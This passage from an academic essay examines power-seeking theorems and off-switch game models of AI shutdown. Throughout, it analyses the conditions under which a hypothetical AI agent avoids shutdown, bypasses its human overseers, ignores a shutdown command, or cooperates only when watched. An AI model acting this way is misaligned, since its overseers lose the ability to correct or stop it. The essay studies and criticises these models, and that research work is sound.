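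Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can go to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With a choice of nine states, it is 9/10.

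These figures depend on how one draws the rewards. If one draws only reward functions that favour shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count reward functions in a way that doesn't depend on a particular distribution. They take any reward function and list all the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states, and they call this list its orbit. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second. They compare this to a vote, and add in a footnote that every member of the orbit gets one vote, although designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

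The basic theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures available after the other, the action with more futures is optimal for most reward functions. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set of futures with one that favours the larger set, by exchanging the rewards of matching states. No two reward functions get the same partner, so at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller.

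This version holds for any discount rate, but few environments contain such exact copies. A second version applies more widely, to agents that maximize their average reward in the long run. If such an agent could stay forever in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to settle in a different one. Shutdown is one such state, and the agent cannot leave it to reach the others, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Survival is therefore optimal under most reward functions over those outcomes, although few of these functions resemble the game's real score.

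The theorem implies only that a robot will tend not to stay in the exact middle of a room, not that it will avoid passing through it. An action that increases power also isn't always the best one for most goals. Power is an average over goals, so an action can increase it by being extremely useful for a few goals while most goals do better with something else. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

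Turner and colleagues give mixed evidence about the purpose of their idealizations. They look forward to work on agents that are not optimal and cannot see their whole environment, which suggests that their assumptions of optimality and full observability are Galilean. But they also say that power-seeking tendencies arise "not from anthropomorphism, but from certain graphical symmetries", meaning symmetries in the map of which states lead to which. This claim is minimalist because it is about a difference-maker and implies that the agent's other properties don't matter much, and a small example is enough to test it.

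### Three end states and six orderings

Suppose an agent can shut down or continue, and if it continues it will choose between two end states, A and B. It cares only about whether it ends in shutdown, A or B. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these three end states in six ways.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Optimal choice | Chance that a less precise agent shuts down |
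|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Shut down | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Shut down | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Continue to A | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Continue to B | 0.11 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Continue to A | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Continue to B | 0.04 |

The optimal agent continues in four of the six orderings, because two of the three end states require it to continue. The last column describes an agent that sometimes picks a poor option. It chooses each end state with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the reward there, which gives weights of about 20.1, 2.7 and 1 for rewards of 3, 1 and 0. This agent also favours continuing in four of the six orderings.

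Other agents give similar results. An agent that seeks the lowest reward shuts down only when shutdown has a reward of 0, so it also continues in four orderings. If the less precise agent's rewards are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, it chooses almost at random. Its chance of shutting down is then 0.39, 0.32 or 0.29, depending on the reward for shutdown, so in all six orderings it is more likely to continue than to shut down.

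These agents agree because they respond only to rewards and not to the names of the end states. Over all six orderings, any such agent must choose each of the three end states equally often on average, so it shuts down a third of the time. This holds however good or bad the agent is at getting what it wants.

The result depends on the agent's patience. Suppose that A and B are one step further away than shutdown, and that the extra step earns no reward. An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 values a delayed reward of 3 at 2.7 and behaves as before. But if the discount rate is below one third, a delayed 3 is worth less than an immediate 1, and the agent shuts down in four of the six orderings. The shutdown theorem is therefore about far-sighted agents.

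### Agents that can be pointed elsewhere

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that optimality is unnecessary and identified retargetability as what the different agents have in common. A procedure that takes some setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice is retargetable from shutdown to continuing if a fixed rearrangement of the setting's entries turns every setting that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing. If there are n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour continuing as favour shutdown. In the example n is 2, because one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for A or B, which gives the ratio of four to two.

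A procedure that picks an end state at random trivially satisfies the definition, since it continues two times out of three whatever the rewards. Picking a random action at every step is quite different. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to turning a steering wheel at random, which won't get a driver far, as opposed to driving to a random destination.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to learning algorithms, using the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. The learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards for items could not have made it leave. An algorithm that explores better is easier to redirect. If the rewards lead it to stay in the first room with the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will make it leave to get the sword. They therefore expect training methods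 to become more retargetable as they improve, and trained agents to start seeking power once they can carry out plans that require it.

Without retargetability, the tendency disappears: an agent that shuts down whatever its rewards are continues in none of the six orderings, though it is useless for most purposes. The tendency also disappears without the difference in numbers. If A is the only alternative to shutdown, each wins in half of the orderings. But the tendency survives changes in how well the agent chooses, so optimality passes the minimalist test. Turner and Tadepalli's argument also somewhat resembles Batterman's approach, because it shows that decision-makers with very different workings belong to one class.

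They list cases where their results don't apply or are no cause for concern. A system that people have successfully aligned might avoid shutdown for good reasons, as a robot cartographer might while making a map. Other systems may not be retargetable, or may be retargetable only over their immediate actions, not over final outcomes.

### Agents that learn their goals

All of these results leave the reward function open, but engineers train AI systems toward particular behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the tendency to seek power remains after training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal.

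Their illustration is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was equally consistent with the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or continue into states it never visited during training. Its rewards for those states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any other unseen state gives a goal that fits the training equally well. The counting argument therefore still applies within the training-compatible set. If the agent can reach and keep returning to n other states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine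 such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

The agent must again be patient. In this model it receives the shutdown reward once, but it receives the reward of any other state on every visit. The condition is that the discounted visits to a state add up to more than one. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state where it can stay, the total is 3.9 at a discount rate of 0.9 but 0.67 at 0.8.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. Besides making assumptions about patience and a finite number of states, they assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, that the agent cannot return to any familiar state, and that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set.

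Most of the conclusion depends on that random choice. Training fixes how the agent behaves in familiar states, and the model treats everything else as left to chance. The CoinRun agent, however, learned to run to the end of the levels it knew and did the same in levels it had never seen, so it generalized a pattern, although the wrong one. If engineers had often switched an agent off during training and rewarded it for cooperating, it might well cooperate in new situations too, or it might have learned something subtly different, such as cooperating only when someone is watching. Krakovna and Kramar's model cannot represent the difference between these cases, because rearranging the rewards for unseen states removes any connection with familiar ones.

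Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is still an advance, because it excludes goals that training would have ruled out, which Turner and colleagues included. But like Turner and colleagues, they count all the goals they include equally.

### Redescribing shutdown

We can test the even count by changing only the description of the agent and its situation. Suppose the machine can shut down with a blank screen, a blue one or a picture of a sheep, so that the example has five end states, three of them harmless. If all five have different rewards, there are 120 orderings, and each end state has the highest reward in equally many of them. So 72 orderings, or 60 per cent, favour shutting down. With a single shutdown state the figure was 33 per cent, although nothing that matters has changed.

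With eight pictures to choose from, 80 per cent of orderings favour shutdown. If a more detailed description instead divides A and B into 50 outcomes each, and shutdown remains a single state, only one ordering in 101 favours shutdown.

This is a simplified form of the Dreamland problem, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) raises against the theorems. In Thorstad's version, designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

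Unlike the poison result for predators and prey, this one lacks representational robustness, because a change of description reverses the answer.

Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of Montezuma's Revenge has a similar feature. The player starts with five available actions. Suppose four lead to death and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If the agent's rewards attach to actions, at least four times as many orderings favour one of the fatal actions as favour the ladder. If they attach to outcomes, most orderings favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli think retargeting over actions is less worrying and also less useful, since people want to direct AI systems toward results. That is a reasonable argument for counting outcomes, but it is not part of the theorem.

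Rewards can also attach to features that several outcomes share. Suppose an agent that has learned to care about following instructions and producing output is told to shut down. Shutdown satisfies the first concern, and A and B both satisfy the second. If one concern has a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, the agent shuts down under one of the two possible assignments. There are still three end states, but the four-to-two majority against shutdown has become a tie.

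A defender can answer that the count should include only differences that the agent's goals might track. Engineers train AI systems to affect things outside themselves, such as text, packages or software, so such a system is unlikely to care which picture it displays while switched off. It may care a lot about differences between the many outcomes it could bring about by continuing. On this view, the three harmless states should count as one, which restores the majority for continuing.

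That seems the right way to defend the result. But the argument now depends on an empirical claim about which differences trained systems care about, and the theorems provide no evidence for it. The same standard may also group together the outcomes where the system disobeys its operators, as the example with two concerns does.

### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad asks whether the theorems support the conclusion that AI systems are likely to seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity. An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), listed five difficulties, including that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. The 2026 paper concentrates on three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues.

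Thorstad calls one problem with the power-seeking theorems premise shifting. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is much less than disempowering humanity. Thorstad would not rob a bank, even though money would help with many goals, because other things matter too. Power in the theorems' sense is also compatible with benevolence, since an agent that wants to save the whales will do better with more options. Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

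The strongest reply is that avoiding shutdown is serious in itself. People who deploy a system rely on being able to switch it off if it misbehaves, and they lose that safeguard if it resists, whether or not it wants anything more. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), adds that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict how agents behave if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. But Thorstad is right that a separate argument is needed to connect resistance to shutdown with the disempowerment of humanity, and Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture on that point.

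The objection from threat durability poses a dilemma about Dreamland. If the theorem applies to Dreamland, engineers have an easy solution, because they can build a Dreamland and teach agents about it. If it does not apply, because any sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and we can infer little from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

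A defender should accept the second half of the dilemma and give up counting states as such. An agent that cares about the outside world will treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, so Dreamland will not solve the problem, and the agent may still have many reasons to keep operating. But the strength of those reasons depends on the content of its goals, so judging it would require finding out what goals trained systems have.

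Thorstad's last and deepest objection is that facts about rearranged rewards are "motivationally inert", meaning that we can learn little from them about how a given agent will behave. An agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime more likely.

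Suppose designers try to train an agent to shut down on request and succeed with probability q. When they fail, its rewards rank shutdown and the alternatives in random order. The overall chance that the agent continues is 2/3 of (1 − q) if there are two alternatives to shutdown, and nearly all of (1 − q) if there are a thousand. For q = 0.99, these figures are 0.67 and 1.0 per cent. Adding alternatives to the first two can therefore raise the risk by at most half, and the risk can never exceed the designers' failure rate. The main question is how often designers fail, whereas the theorems describe only what happens when they do.

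Krakovna and Kramar give the best answer to Thorstad. Their argument applies to goals that produce identical behaviour throughout training, so designers cannot choose between them from that behaviour alone. In Thorstad's example, a person's upbringing covers situations very like the one with the old lady. An AI system in an unfamiliar situation has had no such preparation, and CoinRun shows that a system can then pursue the wrong goal competently. This makes a low value of q more plausible in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that every compatible goal is equally likely.

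Thorstad expects more capable systems to generalize better. When asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused to infect people with tumours to speed up its research, and Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand what people mean. The refusal is some evidence that a capable system does not fill in unfamiliar cases at random. But a system's answer to a hypothetical question is a weak guide to what it would do with real control over a laboratory, and a system could know that people disapprove of an action and still take it.

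### Which falsehoods were harmless

The small example puts the variations on one scale. Each figure is the share of reward assignments for which the agent favours continuing.

| Change to the example | Share that favour continuing |
|---|---|
| None (optimal and patient agent, one shutdown state) | 67% |
| The agent makes mistakes but usually prefers higher rewards | 67% |
| The agent seeks the lowest reward | 67% |
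| The agent values a reward one step later at less than a third | 33% |
| The agent shuts down whatever its rewards | 0% |
| Three harmless end states replace shutdown | 40% |
| Rewards attach to two features instead of three end states | 50% |

Optimality was a harmless idealization, since the result still held when theorists dropped it, and they learned from dropping it what had been producing the result. The exact values of the rewards don't matter either, provided that they differ. Patience does matter, so it has to be one of the conditions, but this is not much of a restriction for a system built for long projects.

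By contrast, counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally is a core factor by the minimalist's own test, even though it looks like an auxiliary assumption that conveniently gives "most" a meaning. The result changes when one redescribes the end states or attaches rewards to features. A minimalist model has to represent its core factors accurately, but nobody has shown that training distributes goals in anything like this way, and the CoinRun results suggest that it doesn't.

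Theorists could use experiments to look for a better account of how goals vary. Researchers could train many copies of a system with slightly different rewards, data and starting points, put each copy in an unfamiliar situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown, and count how many avoid it. They would be counting systems that training actually produces, and the result would not depend on whether someone describes a blank screen and a blue one as different outcomes.

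## The off-switch game read for two different purposes

The agents in the power-seeking theorems know exactly what they want, and they avoid shutdown under most of the goals the theorems consider. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed that a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off if it is uncertain what the person wants. Other researchers have since changed most of the model's assumptions, and the robot often stops deferring when they do. Whether this counts against the model depends on its purpose, and the same equations can serve two different purposes, as Weisberg showed with the spring model of a chemical bond.

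### The game and its numbers

A robot is considering an action. It wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure whether she would like the result. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she knows what the action is worth to her but can't write down all her preferences for the robot.

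Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to her. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. If she never errs, deferring is worth 5, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, although nobody has programmed it to value the switch.

The main theorem extends this to any beliefs the robot might have. If the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard decision-theory result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

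Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.5(1 − e) × 10 − 0.5e × 6 = 5 − 8e. The robot defers only if this is at least 2, the value of acting, which requires e to be at most 0.375. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 90 per cent sure the action is good, acting is worth 8.4 and deferring is worth 9 − 9.6e, so it defers only if e is at most 0.0625.

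| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 0 | 3.75 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9 | 6.25% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the top row, the robot is completely uncertain whether to act, so it defers to any human whose judgment is better than chance. In the bottom row, it has nothing to learn from the human, so it bypasses anyone who might err and is indifferent between deferring and not deferring to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is certain about what it should do and the child is a poor judge, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

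### What the authors claimed

Most of the paper's language is minimalist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the game "captures the essence of one actor allowing itself to be switched off". They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract stand-in for situations that might involve many people, many machines, deception and physical coercion. They wanted the simplest model that still gave "qualitative results that we expect to generalize".

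"The Off-Switch Game" also attributes the robot's deference to two factors, its uncertainty about the human's preferences and her effectiveness at choosing in accordance with them. Summaries of the game usually mention only the uncertainty. The paper tests what happens when each factor is removed. A robot that is certain defers only to a perfectly rational human. A human whose decisions are unrelated to the action's value is no more useful to the robot than a lightning strike that might disable it. In the example, deferring to someone who flips a coin is worth 1, half as much as acting.

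There are also signs of a Galilean purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption of a rational human untenable in many situations. They replace it with a human who errs more often when less is at stake, and find that the robot still defers to the human, H, "provided H is not too irrational". They conclude that machines would be safer if designers left them suitably unsure of their goals. They also plan to study repeated interactions and robots with mistaken models of the human, as a Galilean idealizer would.

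But this second claim is hedged, since the paper shows where deference breaks down and ends by calling uncertain systems a promising area for research. Stuart Russell, a co-author, was more ambitious in a 2019 book. Neth, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), reports that Russell took the result to be an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". A proof about real AI systems would need assumptions that real systems and real people satisfy, so Russell's claim is a Galilean promise.

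### Humans who make mistakes

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original calculation for fallible humans assumed that the robot's beliefs were normally distributed and that human error followed a particular formula. They allowed any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how reliably the human decides in each of those two cases.

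Their formula separates two kinds of mistake that the single error rate e combines. Deferring does better than acting at once when the human stops a bad action, and worse when she stops a good one. Suppose the robot that is 90 per cent sure has an overseer who stops every bad action but also one good action in ten. She prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 but forgoes an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, so the robot bypasses her. If the overseer instead stops only one bad action in twenty and never stops a good one, she prevents an expected loss of 0.03 and forgoes nothing, so the robot defers to her.

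A robot may bypass a cautious overseer and defer to a careless one. If a company told its staff to press the off switch whenever they were in doubt, a robot that knew about the instruction would have less reason to let them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list four conditions under which a robot that learns human preferences will shut down when it should. One is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

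Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, went back to bell-shaped beliefs and the original error formula and found the exact limit. The robot defers when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

Here μ is the average value the robot expects from the action, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs about that value, and β measures how error-prone the human is, with 0 for a perfect one. The robot with even odds has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 8. If its beliefs followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, it would defer to anyone with a β of up to 16. A person with a β of 16 would stop an action worth 10 about 35 per cent of the time and allow one worth −6 about 41 per cent of the time. For the robot that is 90 per cent sure, the limit is about 1.4, and a person at that limit would allow an action worth −6 only about once in 80 times.

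A Galilean idealizer needs this kind of formula because, like the correction to the pendulum's period, it shows in advance how much distortion the result can bear. It also implies that deference weakens as the robot learns. If σ falls by half and the average stays the same, the highest tolerable β falls to a quarter. In the extreme case, the robot has learned all it can and no longer has a reason to ask, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have called the problem of fully updated deference. Designers could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

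In Neth's main example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. A 1.2 per cent chance of a misleading answer is enough to cancel this advantage. An answer can mislead because the communication channel is noisy, or because the user is lying or deceiving herself.

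Neth also shows that a robot can learn from a person's answer without deferring to it. Suppose the robot that is 90 per cent sure of its action proposes it to someone who errs 10 per cent of the time, and she refuses. She would refuse a good action in 9 per cent of cases and a bad one in another 9 per cent, so the robot now gives the action an even chance of being good. Acting still has an expected value of 2, so a robot that could choose again after hearing her would go ahead.

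This undermines one of the game's attractions. Designers can't specify human preferences correctly, and the robot's uncertainty about them was supposed to make that unnecessary. But if human answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs, which Neth argues are presumably just as hard to specify. A sufficiently confident system might permanently turn the sky orange to stop climate change without asking anyone first.

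By contrast, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found support for the original explanation in a more realistic set-up. Their robot uses real machine-learning models to learn the human's taste from her choices, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter she prefers, instead of starting with a ready-made belief about the action. She chooses at random when the options seem nearly equal to her. As in the original game, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

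### Humans who know less than the robot

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but gives each side private information.

In their example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files from a human's computer. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes a 1.0 system, which is worth −5, and code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on a 2.0 system, which is worth −1.

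If the assistant always asks and can't say which code it has, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is new, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant acts without consulting a perfectly rational human half the time.

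If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, there is again a best policy in which it always defers to her. But letting the assistant say somewhat more, or the human see somewhat more, can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed a case where adding one more possible message turns an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. In another case, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the human sees only the first digit of her version number, but about just one kind when she sees the whole number.

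Bypassing her in these cases raises the payoff she shares with the assistant. Garber and colleagues argue that there may still be reason to object, because a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about.

### Faulty robots, longer tasks and several robots

A robot may also be wrong about its own uncertainty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines an action that is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal chance. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates that the action is worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain how good the action is but sure that it is good, so it ignores the command to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases this loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which exceeds the best possible gain of 2. Carey found that a robot with a hard-wired response to the command did better, unless it could find a way around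 the button. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Neth questions whether a robot would always want to learn. The comparison with free information rests on Good's theorem, which assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome sometimes prefer not to know, because evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, and an agent that assigns any probability to updating wrongly does better to refuse information in some situations.

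Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, let the game run for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, it learns only that this action is bad, so it stays on to propose the other. Letting the human also answer "wait" is a small change that restores deference, because "shut down" then means that she doesn't want any of the actions. When answering takes up her time, the robot sometimes acts without asking, as most people would want from a household robot picking up a mug. Carey's faulty robot carries out the plan that the human rejected, but Freedman and Gleave add that their disobedient robots usually pause or become cautious and are unlikely to do so.

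Agrawal and colleagues showed that several robots can bypass a human even if each would defer when acting alone. In their example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign. Each thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. With a standard deviation of 1 and a β of 1, the limit for deferring is 0.5, so either agent acting alone would ask the marketing manager. But if both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint result is 0.4 times the value of one plus 0.6 times the value of the other. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm. Both agents therefore launch without asking, and this is the only stable outcome in which neither chooses at random.

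If the campaigns' values simply added up, both agents would defer. They would also lose nothing by waiting for a manager who never erred, since she would always pick the best combination. The failure requires both human error and interaction between the agents.

### Why the same results count differently

A minimalist expects deference to disappear when its core factors are removed, while a Galilean idealizer needs it to survive when the model's assumptions are made more realistic, so the same findings have different implications for each.

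| What researchers changed | What happened | For a minimalist | For a Galilean idealizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any beliefs and any pattern of human error (Wängberg and colleagues) | Deference depends on five numbers | Supports the model, since the bell curve and the error formula were dispensable | Progress, but overseers must meet a condition |
| Human answers can mislead (Neth) | Confident robots stop deferring | To be expected, since the human is less effective | A failure under ordinary conditions |
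| The human lacks information (Garber and colleagues) | The best policy sometimes bypasses her | Clarifies that an effective human has to be an informed one | A failure that may become more common as AI systems learn more than people |
| The robot's values contain an error (Carey) | It ignores the shutdown command | To be expected, since the robot was sure the action was good | A failure in the very case for which people want an off switch |
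| Many rounds (Freedman and Gleave) | It stays on to try something else | Adds a condition | A failure with a partial repair |
| Two robots (Agrawal and colleagues) | Both may act unasked | Adds a condition | A failure wherever robots' effects interact |

On the minimalist reading, the model has done well. Most of the changes that ended deference weakened one of the two factors that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named. A misinformed or misunderstood human chooses less effectively, and Carey's robot had no doubt that the action was good. These results support the explanation, just as removing the predators supported the explanation of the poison result. The model does need some amendments, because the number of rounds, the number of robots and the robot's attitude to risk also matter while the robot remains uncertain about what the human wants. These conditions narrow the claim but do not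 replace the explanation.

On the Galilean reading, the off-switch game no longer supports a general guarantee that uncertain robots will defer to realistic humans. It still supports a narrower claim, that one robot will defer for one decision if the human is well informed and her error rate is below a known limit. Whether people meet that limit depends on the question and on how confident the robot is. In Carro's debate experiments, judges were still wrong 42 per cent of the time, which is too often even for the robot with even odds. People may know their own preferences better than they know mirror life, but they would have to be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time to satisfy a robot that is 99 per cent sure. Researchers have also mostly relaxed the game's assumptions one at a time. Garber and colleagues, for instance, kept the rational human, the single round and the free feedback.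 Nobody yet knows how much human error would still allow deference if all of these assumptions were relaxed together.

Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, a single one could be irreversible. This is a strong objection to relying on the theorem for safety, but it doesn't count against the claim that uncertainty explains why a robot would defer, because an explanation of a tendency can allow exceptions.

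Some recent designs no longer depend on uncertainty alone. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the game to many steps, and their agent defers because of the rewards it has learned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate safety terms to the agent's objectives, including one for keeping the off switch working. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the shutdown command works like an emergency stop, and its value doesn't depend on the task.

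A minimalist can accept all these designs, since a robot may have more than one reason to defer. For a Galilean idealizer, they are a change of plan, because they make deference depend less on the robot's uncertainty. They could therefore still work after the robot has learned what people want, or wrongly believes that it has.

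## Multiple-models idealization and the independence of the models

Galilean and minimalist idealizers may disagree about the purpose of the off-switch game, but each is judging a single model. A multiple-models idealizer keeps several incompatible models, and these should have different errors. Alignment theorists have several mathematical models of why AI systems might seek power, and several pictures of what a trained language model is. How strongly agreement within either group supports a conclusion depends on what its members have in common.

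### Generality, realism and precision

Levins wanted models to be general, realistic and precise, and argued that no manageable model could be all three. Many fishery biologists gave up generality in return for precise forecasts about a single stock of fish. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism, writing general equations such as Lotka and Volterra's and hoping that the unrealistic assumptions would cancel out. Levins himself gave up precision. He assumed that a curve rises or falls without specifying its equation, so he could predict that species in uncertain environments tolerate a broader range of conditions, but not how much broader.

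Precision can conflict with generality. A model in which a population grows by exactly 20 per cent a year fits fewer lakes than one in which it grows by between 10 and 30 per cent. Matthewson's *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* examines trade-offs of this kind. Orzack and Sober deny that the three qualities have to conflict, but even if they are right, a modeler can justify keeping several models as long as each model now available does something the others can't.

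If one of the US National Weather Service's three models misses a storm, forecasters needn't discard it, since it may do better on the next one. By contrast, scientists can keep only one of a set of rival models. Chemists can propose several structures for the haemoglobin molecule, an example Levins mentioned, but the molecule has only one, and evidence can decide between them.

Levins contrasted this with two measures of how evenly a species is spread over its surroundings, using data from 21 collections of fruit flies in Puerto Rico. One measure came from information theory. The other was 1 divided by the chance that two randomly picked flies of the same species came from the same collection. A perfectly evenly spread species scores 21 on both. *Drosophila melanogaster* scored 14.4 on the first and 10.5 on the second, and a species he labelled X6 scored 13.9 and 12.0, so which species is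 more evenly spread depends on the measure. Levins thought that neither measure was the true one and that biologists should report both.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose three models are used to answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the three models share an assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, and that all three are wrong whenever it is false. For each model to be wrong 30 per cent of the time overall, it must be wrong 12.5 per cent of the time when the assumption is true. If their errors are independent in that case, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or 20.2 per cent.

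When the three models agree, they are 93 per cent likely to be right if their errors are independent. If they share the doubtful assumption, the figure is 73 per cent, barely better than the 70 per cent for a single model. Adding more models that share the assumption eventually makes their agreement less reliable. When ten such models all agree, they are right only 51 per cent of the time. Ten models that each err separately one time in eight would all reach the right answer only about a quarter of the time, so their unanimity is a sign of a shared mistake.

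These figures depend on treating each model like a witness who is right or wrong with some probability. Harris argues that this kind of independence can justify robustness analysis in few cases, if any. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply, accepts the criticism but argues that agreement can still raise confidence in small steps. But high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. Listing what the models share is therefore more useful in practice than counting how many agree.

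### Stripping a meadow

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many goals call for the same means. Besides the theorems of Turner and colleagues, three formal treatments of it are easiest to compare on one example, in which an agent can strip a meadow for materials or leave it alone.

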